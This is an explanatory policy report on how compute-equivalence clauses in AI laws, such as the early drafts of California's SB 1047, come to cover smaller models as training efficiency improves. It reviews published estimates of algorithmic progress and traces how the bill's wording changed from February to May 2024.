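# How compute-equivalence clauses come to cover smaller AI models as training grows more efficient

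## What a compute-equivalence clause says and why it reaches smaller models each year

A compute-equivalence clause is a provision in an AI law, or in a proposal for one, that extends the law's duties to any model that performs as well as a model trained with a stated amount of computing. It usually accompanies a compute threshold, a simpler rule that covers every model trained with more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations, such as 10^26. The clause adds models that took fewer operations to train but perform equally well. Early drafts of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of very large AI models, contained such a clause, and the European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a related power. Each year, developers learn to get the same performance from less computing, so a compute-equivalence clause can come to cover models that are far smaller and cheaper to train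 than its drafters had in mind, perhaps eventually including models that hobbyists make and give away.

### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, using a large body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is a total, not a speed, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) says that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP would take about 10,000 of these chips running at full capacity for a year.

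Lawmakers care about this number because it helps predict a model's potential for harm. Experiments have found that a model's loss (its error on data it did not see in training) falls smoothly as training compute grows, a pattern known as a scaling law. Models with lower loss tend to be better at practical tasks, and more capable models tend to have more scope for harm. All of these links are loose. Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise treats it as a less direct proxy than capability.

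A compute threshold is practical because a developer can work out a planned model's training compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing how the model works. More compute also costs more money, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, assuming a price they call rather optimistic; the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) put the cost at about $100 million. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, used a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10^25.

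A given amount of training compute predicts a model's capability only for a given state of the art. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning the performance a developer obtains per unit of training compute, keeps improving through better model designs, training procedures and data. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 separate improvements to pretraining, the long main phase of training, in just two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. With enough such improvements, a model trained with a tenth of the compute can match its predecessor, and a threshold based only on compute misses it. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's pre-hearing analysis of the bill, explains the clause as a response to this problem. According to the analysis, training was becoming more efficient so quickly that the compute number alone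 might soon be insufficient, and the bill's author wanted models powerful enough to cause critical harm to stay covered.

Adding such a clause sacrifices some of the convenience of a compute threshold, because compute is known in advance but performance can be measured only once the model exists. Applying the phrase "as well as" also requires choosing how to measure performance. Regulators could compare loss or scores on a set of test questions, and they could test the model fresh from pretraining or after further refinement, with or without clever prompting. Heim and Koessler raise these problems about effective compute, a measure that combines training compute and algorithmic efficiency into one number, and they recommended against using it in regulation until it had been standardised. A compute-equivalence clause raises the same problems, even if its text doesn't mention effective compute.

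### Frozen and moving references

A compute-equivalence clause compares models with a reference model, which may be real or hypothetical. Heim and Koessler noted that by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A clause that referred to a 10^26-operation model of 2024 used a reference model that nobody had publicly shown when the clause was drafted.

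How the clause's coverage changes over time depends on whether its reference includes a date. A reference such as "10^26 FLOP in 2024" fixes the performance level at what 2024 methods could achieve with that much compute. As methods improve, developers need less compute to match it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares proposals for such thresholds, for example 10^25 FLOP at 2023 efficiency, to the way economists state prices in a particular year's dollars.

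A moving reference behaves differently, depending on what it is tied to. If the clause has no date and refers to whatever 10^26 FLOP would yield with current methods, the reference improves as methods do. The compute needed to match it stays at 10^26 FLOP, and only a developer with unusually good methods could match it with less. If the reference is the best model in existence, the compute needed to match it rises, because leading developers keep using more. Training compute for notable models had been growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote, and they read the EU Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which mentions "the most advanced" models, as this kind of reference. If the reference is the best model that anyone can download, it jumps upward with each strong release, and the rule stops covering weaker models.

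Only the frozen reference carries a clause steadily down to smaller models.

### The formula and a four-year example

Let C0 be the training compute of the reference model and t0 its date. Let g be the factor by which algorithmic efficiency improves in a year. The required compute, meaning what current methods need to match the reference model at time t, is then

R(t) = C0 / g^(t − t0)

With g = 3, developers need a third of the original compute after one year and a ninth after two. The money falls faster, because each operation also gets cheaper. If h is the yearly factor by which compute per dollar grows, and K0 the original cost, then

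K(t) = K0 / (g × h)^(t − t0)

The factor h appears in the cost but not in the required compute. Heim and Koessler stress that cheaper chips let more people afford a training run of a given size but do not change what a given number of operations can produce. So h affects who can make a covered model, while g affects how little compute a covered model may have taken to train.

In this example, the reference is 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2024, costing $100 million, with g = 3 and h = 1.3. These illustrative rates match round figures that Scher and Thiergart (2024) drew from earlier estimates in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, but measured values of g vary considerably.

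| End of year | Required compute (FLOP) | Cost of the training run |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.0 × 10^26 | $100 million |
| 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $26 million |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $6.6 million |
| 2027 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $1.7 million |
| 2028 | 1.2 × 10^24 | $430,000 |

Over four years, the required compute falls by a factor of 81 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3) and the cost by a factor of about 231. "Smaller" here means trained with less compute, but these models usually have fewer parameters too. Heim and Koessler point out that, for a given design and a well-balanced training run, the number of parameters can be inferred from the compute.

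At these rates, the required compute drops tenfold about every 2.1 years and the cost tenfold about every 1.7. If they continued, the cost would fall below $10,000 in late 2031, which a determined hobbyist could afford. That is a long time to assume constant rates, and the result is very sensitive to g. Matching the reference at the end of 2028 would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP and $2.2 million if g = 2, but 10^22 FLOP and about $3,500 if g = 10. The measured value of g depends on the performance measure used, so an agency or court that chooses the measure also determines, intentionally or not, how fast the clause extends to smaller models.

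*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had already made a similar calculation for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. It assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 8.4 months and compute per dollar every 2.1 years. On those assumptions, training a model equal to GPT-4 would cost $50 million in 2022, $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026. As a rule of thumb, CNAS estimated that the cost of any fixed capability falls roughly a thousandfold in five years. It also said the projection could fail if progress in chips stalled or leading companies kept their better methods to themselves.

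R(t) is an estimate of the training compute at which coverage becomes possible, and it has no legal force of its own. A developer who uses more than R(t) operations but trains badly may produce a model that falls short of the reference and stays outside the clause. Between R(t) and the original 10^26 operations, the operation count alone can't determine whether the clause covers a model, so somebody has to test it. In the example, this range spans a factor of 3 after one year and 81 after four.

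### The access effect and the performance effect

Better methods help rich developers as well as poor ones, which complicates the idea that small models simply catch up. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe this with a simple model in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Performance p depends on the compute budget b and the current state of algorithms, p = f_a(b). The compute budget depends on the money invested i and the current price of hardware, b = f_h(i). So p = f_a(f_h(i)), and both functions improve over time.

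Each year, a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more actors can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given sum of money also buys higher performance, which they call the performance effect. They illustrate both with a large company, a mid-sized firm and an individual, each spending a constant amount, and a "Capability X" that appears above a certain level of performance. The large company gets the capability first, then the firm, then the individual. By the time the individual has it, the large company's models are well beyond it.

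In the example, a developer who spends $430,000 at the end of 2028 can match the 10^26 FLOP model of 2024. One who spends $100 million at that time can buy 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP, which with 2028 methods is equivalent to about 2.3 × 10^28 FLOP in 2024, so the gap between the two developers is still about 230-fold.

A compute-equivalence clause with a frozen reference fixes a level of performance. As that level takes less compute to reach, more developers can reach it (the access effect), and the clause covers them too. The performance effect doesn't change the clause's coverage, because the large company's model was covered from the start.

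A raw compute threshold adjusts for neither effect. At the end of 2028, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP would be exempt from a 10^26 threshold even though it matched the 10^26 model of 2024. A new model trained just above 10^26 FLOP would be far more capable than that 2024 model but carry the same duties. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that cheaper hardware brings more developers over a raw threshold, because more of them can afford that much compute. But this is slow by comparison. With h = 1.3, a run of 10^26 FLOP would still cost $35 million at the end of 2028, about eighty times the cost of matching the 2024 model.

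Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out changes in spending and differences in developers' methods. They cite about $4.6 million for training GPT-3 in 2020 and a reported figure of up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 four years later. Such secrecy slows the access effect for outsiders. The formula's g then describes developers with the best methods, and a hobbyist who relies on published work needs more compute than R(t) for as long as the better methods stay private. CNAS thought the slowdown might be limited, since the open-source community can improve algorithms on small models and some of what the leading companies know leaks out.

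### Training, distilling and downloading

The model of Pilz and colleagues also initially assumes that people can use only the AI models they train themselves. In practice, a person can get a capable small model by training it from scratch, adapting an existing model or copying its abilities, or downloading a finished one. The formula gives the cost of training from scratch but provides little information about the alternatives.

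Adapting a model usually means fine-tuning it, which is further training on new data. Heim and Koessler put the compute for fine-tuning at around 1 percent of that used in pretraining in the usual case, and at about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. Yet fine-tuning and other refinements after pretraining can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A developer can also build on somebody else's work through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. In both cases the person's own compute use may be far below K(t), because somebody else had already done the training that used the most compute.

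Under a raw compute threshold, somebody has to decide whether the compute that trained the stronger model counts towards the new model's total. A recital of the EU's AI Act includes the compute for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data, which would include a stronger model's outputs, but it does not mention the compute that trained the stronger model. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute. Under a compute-equivalence clause, this choice does not affect coverage, which depends on how the finished model performs. A distilled model that matches the reference is covered even if its maker spent only a few hundred dollars on it.

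Downloading a model takes no training compute. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, its capability spreads as fast as people can copy the files, and nobody can recall it. Scher and Thiergart observed in 2024 that a personal laptop could already run small models. A person who downloads such a model has not developed it, so a law that places duties on developers would apply to whoever trained and released it. By contrast, a company that sells access to a model over the internet keeps the parameters and can cut a user off.

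Hobbyists may be able to download a model with a given capability long before they could afford to train one. CNAS counted 35 months from DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold to an open equivalent, 14 months for GPT-3 and seven for GPT-3.5. It explained that as the cost of a capability falls, some developer willing to publish the result can eventually afford it. In the four-year example, the end of 2026, when the cost is down to $6.6 million and many companies could pay it, may therefore matter more than the year it falls to $10,000.

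## How fast the compute needed for a given performance falls

The four-year example assumed that required compute falls threefold each year. Published estimates range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold a year, largely because researchers measured different things. Some counted only pretraining, while others included the refinements that follow it. Some tracked the best models of each year, while others looked for the model that needed the least compute to match an older one.

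How fast a clause with a frozen reference widens depends on catch-up progress, the rate at which the minimum compute needed to reach a performance level falls after one developer has reached it. Latecomers know that the level is attainable, and they can often train on the outputs of the models that reached it first, so catch-up progress may be faster than progress at the frontier. A lawmaker who relies on an estimate of frontier progress may therefore underestimate how fast the clause will widen.

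### Pretraining from 2012 to 2023

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI and colleagues analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a statistical model that related how well each one predicted text to its size, training data and date. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which pools such measurements, reports their result as the necessary pretraining compute halving every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gave a range of 2 to 6 for this factor.

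Ho has since described a weakness of this work in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a guide to the subject for Epoch AI. The statistical model treats all developers as equally good at any given date, though they plainly are not. Parker Whitfill argued that this could badly distort the estimate, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower. A recalculation with newer data also widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64.

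The study is now mainly useful as history because it covers only pretraining and stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length before they answer. Ho and a colleague later estimated the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some benchmarks, which would not show up in measurements of pretraining alone.

### A common scale for 38 benchmarks

A benchmark (a standard set of test questions) is useful for measuring progress only while some models pass it and others fail, often for a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by joining 38 benchmarks into one scale. From 1,324 scores by 179 models, they estimated a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, using the relation

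score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100 percent, and α sets how steeply scores on a given benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent.

They then related capability to training compute F:

capability = k × ln(F) + b

The number k measures how much a model gains from more compute, and b measures the quality of its methods and data. Models in the same family share one training recipe, so k can be estimated by comparing family members of different sizes. Across three families of Meta's Llama models, the average k was 0.168. Among leading models, excluding those known to be distilled, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

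This result depends heavily on k, which is estimated from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone implies that the compute needed falls 4-fold a year, and the Llama 3.1 family alone implies 20-fold. Across all three families, the uncertainty range is 1-fold to 50-fold. The central estimate rises to 9-fold if one follows the models with the best methods (the highest b) instead of the most capable ones. The equation also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, because Ho and colleagues had too little data to test this.

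In an appendix to the paper, Ho and colleagues estimate the fall in compute more directly, by tracking the least compute with which any model reached a given capability. The median fall is about 10-fold a year, with individual results ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold. They considered this method unreliable and used it only as a check.

### Scher's estimate of catch-up progress

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) mainly used the direct route in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He took training compute estimates from Epoch AI's database, kept those that Epoch rated confident or likely, and corrected a few apparent errors. He measured performance with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks, and set thresholds every 5 points from 5 to 65.

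For each threshold, Scher listed the models that reached it by release date and kept each one that used less compute than every earlier one on the list. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of these models' compute over time. The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute required to reach that threshold.

At a score of 20, for example, eight of 51 models set the trend, and the compute needed falls 8.6-fold a year. The slope is 70-fold at a threshold of 10, 210-fold at 25, almost 30,000-fold at 45, and 2.1-fold at 50, where only two models set the trend. The median slope is 16-fold a year. Scher also took a weighted mean of the logarithmic slopes, using subjective weights that gave no weight to thresholds of 50 and above, which had few models. This gave 57-fold, which he rounded to 60. Without the threshold at 45, the same weights give about 25-fold.

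The decline at a score of 45 is steep partly because xAI's Grok 3 reached that score first with a very large training run, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with, by Epoch's estimate, much less compute. No developer's methods improved tenfold in that week. Even without Grok 3, though, the line falls more than 3,000-fold a year.

A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba makes the fast rates easier to believe. Scher calculated that Qwen2.5-72B took 8.6 × 10^24 operations to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, took 7.8 × 10^23, about an eleventh as many, and did better on the index's tests. At that rate, the compute needed would fall about 47-fold in a year. However, the newer model reasons at length, and it wrote about 60 million tokens (word fragments) to complete the tests, against 8.5 million for the older one.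 Scher estimated that running the tests cost about $38 on the newer model and $3.40 on the older.

Taking other research into account, he expected catch-up progress of about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

### Objections and replies

The most detailed criticism came from Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind and a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in comments on Scher's post. Shah first argued that the result was largely due to two models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers had reputedly used huge amounts of compute to make up for weak methods. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted mean dropped to 44-fold. Shah withdrew the claim but still thought the drop in the mean was large for the loss of two data points, and he preferred the median.

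Shah also objected to the wide spread of slopes, which he took as a sign that the method is unreliable. In the most reliable part of the data, they range from 1.15-fold to about 19,400-fold a year. When every compute estimate in the database is included, the steepest is an implausible 26 quadrillion-fold. Scher agreed that nobody should trust the exact number, but said that even the lower results mostly exceed the threefold rate he had previously believed.

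Some of the apparent progress may come from training to the test. Later developers have had more time to prepare their models for well-known benchmarks, and the questions leak into training data. Scher accepted both as important limitations. A regulator who used the same public benchmarks to apply a compute-equivalence clause would face the same problem, and might judge a small model equal to the reference model when it is equal only on those questions.

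Reasoning models raise another difficulty because they earn part of their score by computing longer when they answer, so training compute is no longer a good proxy for the total compute a capability requires. Scher replied that reasoning is a real improvement in method. He also thought running costs mattered little for dangerous uses, citing an experiment in which AI systems produced working cyberattack code for about $24 per success. Under a clause that mentions only training compute and performance, a model that matches the performance by computing longer still counts, however much it costs to run.

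The two analyses treat distilled models differently. Ho and colleagues left them out because the compute spent on the stronger model they learn from also contributes to their performance. Scher saw no reason to exclude them from a study of catch-up, since developers will normally use existing models to train new ones and often don't disclose it. Distillation can save a lot of compute. Ho's guide mentions DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities for about 3 percent of the compute.

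Another commenter argued that cheap distillation makes the consequences for governance less serious, because somebody must first pay for the large model. This argument has some force for capabilities that nobody has reached yet, but little for a frozen reference, which describes a level that leading developers passed long ago.

By the end of the exchange, Shah agreed that threefold a year is too low for catch-up progress but still thought Scher's method overstates the rate. The evidence seems to support both points. The direct method measures nearly the quantity that a clause would use, but it has so few models per threshold that it can show only roughly how large the fall is.

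### The forecast for September 2026

Shah and Scher also made testable forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese open-weight model released on 29 September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train and scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index. Shah predicted that a year later the least compute used to train any model scoring 65 would be around 3 × 10^23 operations, a 13-fold fall, with an 80 percent interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. Scher predicted 1.9 × 10^23, a 20-fold fall, with an interval extending a factor of ten in each direction.

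A new version of the index in January 2026 then lowered the leading models' scores from 73 to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three of the tests, removed another and gave more weight to tasks that models carry out as agents. The index has since reached version 5.0.1 and has nine evaluations. A score of 65 on the old scale has no direct equivalent on the new ones, so nobody can settle the forecast exactly as the two men wrote it. A law that used an index score as its reference would have had the same problem.

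DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp can be compared indirectly with later small models by using a common index. The model directory Design for Online lists the DeepSeek model at 32.9, apparently on version 4.0 of the index. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) gave 37 to Alibaba's Qwen3.5 35B A3B, which uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. Epoch AI's separate capability index agrees fairly well, with a score of 144 for both DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and the hosted version of the Qwen model, which Alibaba released on 25 February 2026. These scores suggest that a much smaller model had matched DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp within five months.

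The amount of compute used to train the Qwen model is less certain. A standard approximation is six times the number of parameters in use times the number of training tokens. By that method, the model would have matched Shah's central forecast if it was trained on about 17 trillion tokens, and stayed within his interval with up to 56 trillion. If Alibaba used about as much compute as it did for the similar-sized Qwen3-30B-A3B, the total would be near 8 × 10^23 floating-point operations. That would be a fivefold fall, within both intervals but smaller than both central forecasts, with seven months still to go.

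So the forecasts were probably about right, though how far the compute needed has fallen remains a guess. Models with equal index scores can also differ in specific abilities. Artificial Analysis found that the best small models matched versions of GPT-5 overall but did much worse on factual knowledge, which depends more on the number of parameters.

### Ho's best guess and later figures

In February 2026, after reviewing all the estimates he could find, Ho estimated that the compute needed for a given performance falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. This figure covers all of training, including refinements after pretraining. He stressed that the evidence was poor, because developers seldom disclose their training compute and benchmarks quickly become too easy. Individual comparisons support at least the lower part of his range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about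 the same training compute as GPT-3 did years earlier but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which suggests a rate of 2- to 5-fold a year.

A tenfold gain in efficiency each year is hard to reconcile with how little the design of language models has changed. At that rate, efficiency would have risen about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models have much in common. Ho suggests two explanations. One is that training data have improved enormously, partly because developers now use stronger models to write them. The other is that some improvements in method save a larger share of compute in larger training runs, so developers who scale up become more efficient each year even without new discoveries.

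Publications later in 2026 have not narrowed the range. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites 3 to 60, drawing on the studies above, and warns that a treaty's compute thresholds would have to fall as methods improve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports a rate of 3.22 for the cost of running open-weight models, with a 90 percent interval of 1.54 to 6.75. That figure is based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a set of difficult science questions, adjusted for cheaper hardware, and provides little direct evidence about training. Epoch AI's list of its own work, *AI software progress*, included no newer overall rate as of mid-September. Ho's 10-fold figure, with its wide interval, is still the most defensible single estimate of catch-up progress.

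### Gains that appear only with large compute

The second of Ho's explanations comes from experiments at MIT. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's 2024 study implied for 2012 to 2023. They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

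Most components cut compute by less than a factor of two, and their benefits overlapped. Together they cut it 7.9-fold compared with an LSTM, the type of network researchers used before Transformers. Multiplying their separate gains had predicted 21.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues also included published estimates for three improvements they had not tested: 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their parameters at a time, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these estimates by the 7.9-fold saving gives about 76-fold at small scale, far short of 22,000-fold.

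They next trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer at a fairly high level of error, and 29 times as much at a lower level. Extending the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the amount of compute they associate with notable models of 2023, gives a factor of 352.

The savings from one other change also grew with scale. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of training data, a mistake that wastes little compute in small runs and more in big ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that correcting it cut the compute needed 3.7-fold at the 2023 scale. The remaining changes contributed another 2.6-fold, bringing the total to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. In logarithmic terms, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88 percent of the total.

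A developer whose budget stays small therefore sees much slower progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares the two cases using figures from an earlier version of the paper. As compute budgets grew, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 operations, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, or 1.9-fold a year. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from one change, the switch to Transformers.

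These totals depend on a long extrapolation. Ho notes that the experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations, and below 10^17 for the LSTMs, so the curves have to be extended several orders of magnitude beyond the data. Small changes in their slopes change the totals considerably. The paper's earlier version gave a total above 20,000 and a rate of 2.23-fold a year. The abstract for the 2026 ICML conference gives 6,930, and the latest version gives 3,360. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better tuning might have helped the LSTMs, that they ran no experiments on data, and that they left out everything since 2023, including reasoning. Forethought adds that mixture-of-experts designs may also save more in larger runs, since two other studies found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold, compared with the 2-fold gain used in the MIT total.

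The finding still matters for a compute-equivalence clause, because the rate of progress depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, whose efficiency appears to grow by about 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs but stays at a constant 2-fold advantage over ordinary Transformers. A 2024 reference model is already a Transformer with a sensible balance of size and data, so the two largest gains of the previous decade cannot again reduce the compute needed to match it. A rate measured from 2012 is therefore a poor guide to progress after 2024. Scher's comparisons avoid this problem, since the models in his data date from 2023 to 2025. His fast rates must come mostly from other sources, such as better data, distillation and training in reasoning.

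### Training from scratch on a small budget

The experiments in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) come closest to the situation of a hobbyist who starts from nothing. Patel and Han trained small models using different combinations of public model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The largest runs used 10^19 operations, which would cost about $10 at the price in the four-year example.

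Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better model recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Measured together, they cut it by only 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han explain that their runs were too small to benefit from many newer methods, and that they didn't test synthetic data or anything done after pretraining. Harder tests, such as programming problems, might also have produced a different result. But a hobbyist who trains a model from scratch on public text has much the same materials as they did.

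The falling cost of matching GPT-2 shows a similar trend. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training the model in 2019. In early 2026, the programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay sceptical of the fast estimates, roughly divides this saving into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from using the hardware better, 5-fold from learning methods and 8-fold from data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, together by 40-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

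If rates like these continued, a hobbyist working from scratch would remain far below a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations for well over a decade. Extrapolating that far is risky, because GPT-2 and Patel and Han's test models perform at a much lower level than the 2024 model, and new methods might save much more compute at the higher level. The hobbyist's runs would also be larger than those studied, since $10,000 buys about 10^22 operations at the example's price, a thousand times more than Patel and Han's largest run. Even so, the gap between 1.6-fold and 16-fold a year suggests that small developers catch up quickly mostly because they use other people's models.

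### Years until required compute falls 100-fold and 10,000-fold

If the compute needed for a given performance falls by a constant factor g each year, it falls by a factor of N in log N / log g years. From a reference of 10^26 operations, a 100-fold fall brings the required compute to 10^24 operations, and a 10,000-fold fall brings it to 10^22.

| Yearly fall | Source of the rate | Years to fall 100-fold | Years to fall 10,000-fold |
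|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han, small runs | 10.2 | 20.4 |
| 2.23-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, earlier version | 5.7 | 11.5 |
| 3-fold | Ho's 2024 study, pretraining | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, 38 benchmarks | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 16-fold | Scher, median | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60-fold | Scher, weighted mean | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The lower rows apply to a clause that counts only the final model's training compute and lets the model's developer learn from stronger models. The top row applies to a developer who works alone with public text. The estimates for longer periods are the least reliable, since they assume that a rate measured over a few years will hold for a decade or two. Some sources of improvement will run out. For example, Patel and Han point out that developers can filter the same stock of web pages only so far.

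If the reference is dated to the end of 2024, required compute would fall to 10^22 operations at the end of 2028 at Ho's central rate. It would reach that level in 2027 at the fast end of his 80 percent interval and in 2038 at the slow end.

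## The similar-performance clause in the first drafts of California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of the bill, six of them from February to May. During those months, the bill covered any model that met either a compute threshold of 10^26 operations or a performance test, the compute-equivalence clause. The placement of the words "in 2024" determined whether that clause would widen over time.

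### The wording from February to May

The first text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", or one that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on the benchmarks commonly used for leading models. The drafters did not specify what the performance had to be similar to. The standard was fixed if they meant the 2024 model, but would rise over time if they meant state-of-the-art models in general. Another paragraph covered models that fell short on one benchmark but had "otherwise similar general capability", presumably so that a developer could not avoid coverage by letting a model fail a single test.

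The February text, read literally, might not have covered a model trained with 10^27 operations in 2026. Such a model would not meet the compute test because of its date, and it might not meet the performance test because it was much better than the reference model, not similar to it. A court would probably have rejected that reading. On 20 March the drafters fixed the problem by writing "similar or greater performance" and specifying the reference as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024".

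The year now appeared in both tests. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explained in a footnote to its analysis that the drafters had left it in the compute test by mistake, and the California Legislature's text of 8 April removed it from that test. The performance test still included the year on 16 May, as the struck-out words in the Legislature's text of 5 June show.

| Version | Compute test | Performance test |
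|---|---|---|
| 7 February | More than 10^26 operations "in 2024" | "Similar performance", with no stated reference |
| 20 March | More than 10^26 operations "in 2024" | "Similar or greater performance" to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024" |
| 8 April, unchanged on 16 May | More than 10^26 operations, no date | Same as 20 March |

From April, the bill combined a compute test that would stay at 10^26 operations with a fixed performance standard that would cover smaller models every year. If the drafters had deleted the year from both tests, the performance standard would have risen as training grew more efficient, and the performance test would have added very little.

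Another change in March reworded the performance test to cover a model trained with a quantity of compute "sufficiently large" that one could expect the model to match the reference. Developers could then apply the test from a forecast, which was necessary because their duties started before training. But the wording fits small distilled models badly, since they may match the reference with very little compute of their own. A court could have held that any amount that produces a match is sufficiently large, or that nobody could reasonably expect a match from so little compute.

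The March text also dropped, without replacing it, a phrase that had left the choice of benchmarks to industry practice and standards bodies. The Judiciary Committee asked who would decide which benchmarks counted and judged the definition unclear, and Wiener promised to work on it. The clause's 2024 date made the choice harder, because that year's benchmarks would soon be so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, while a 2024 model might score close to zero on newer ones.

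### What coverage required

According to Wiener's explanation in the committee's analysis, the largest models of early 2024 had used about 10^25 operations, and safety tests had found warning signs in them but no hazardous capabilities. Wiener therefore chose 10^26 as the point where developers should start testing, without claiming that models became dangerous there.

Under the 16 April text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), before training a covered model that wasn't exempt, the developer had to be able to shut the model down and protect its parameters from theft, even by sophisticated and well-funded attackers. It also had to write a safety and security protocol that described its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and send a copy to the Frontier Model Division, a new office in the state's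 Department of Technology. After training, the developer had to run the tests. If they didn't rule out a hazardous capability, it had to put safeguards in place before release, and it had to hold the model back if an unreasonable risk remained. A senior officer had to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury.

The drafts defined a hazardous capability as the ability to enable any of a few very large harms that would be significantly harder to cause "without access to a covered model". These harms were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; $500 million of damage from a model acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a human; and other threats of comparable severity.

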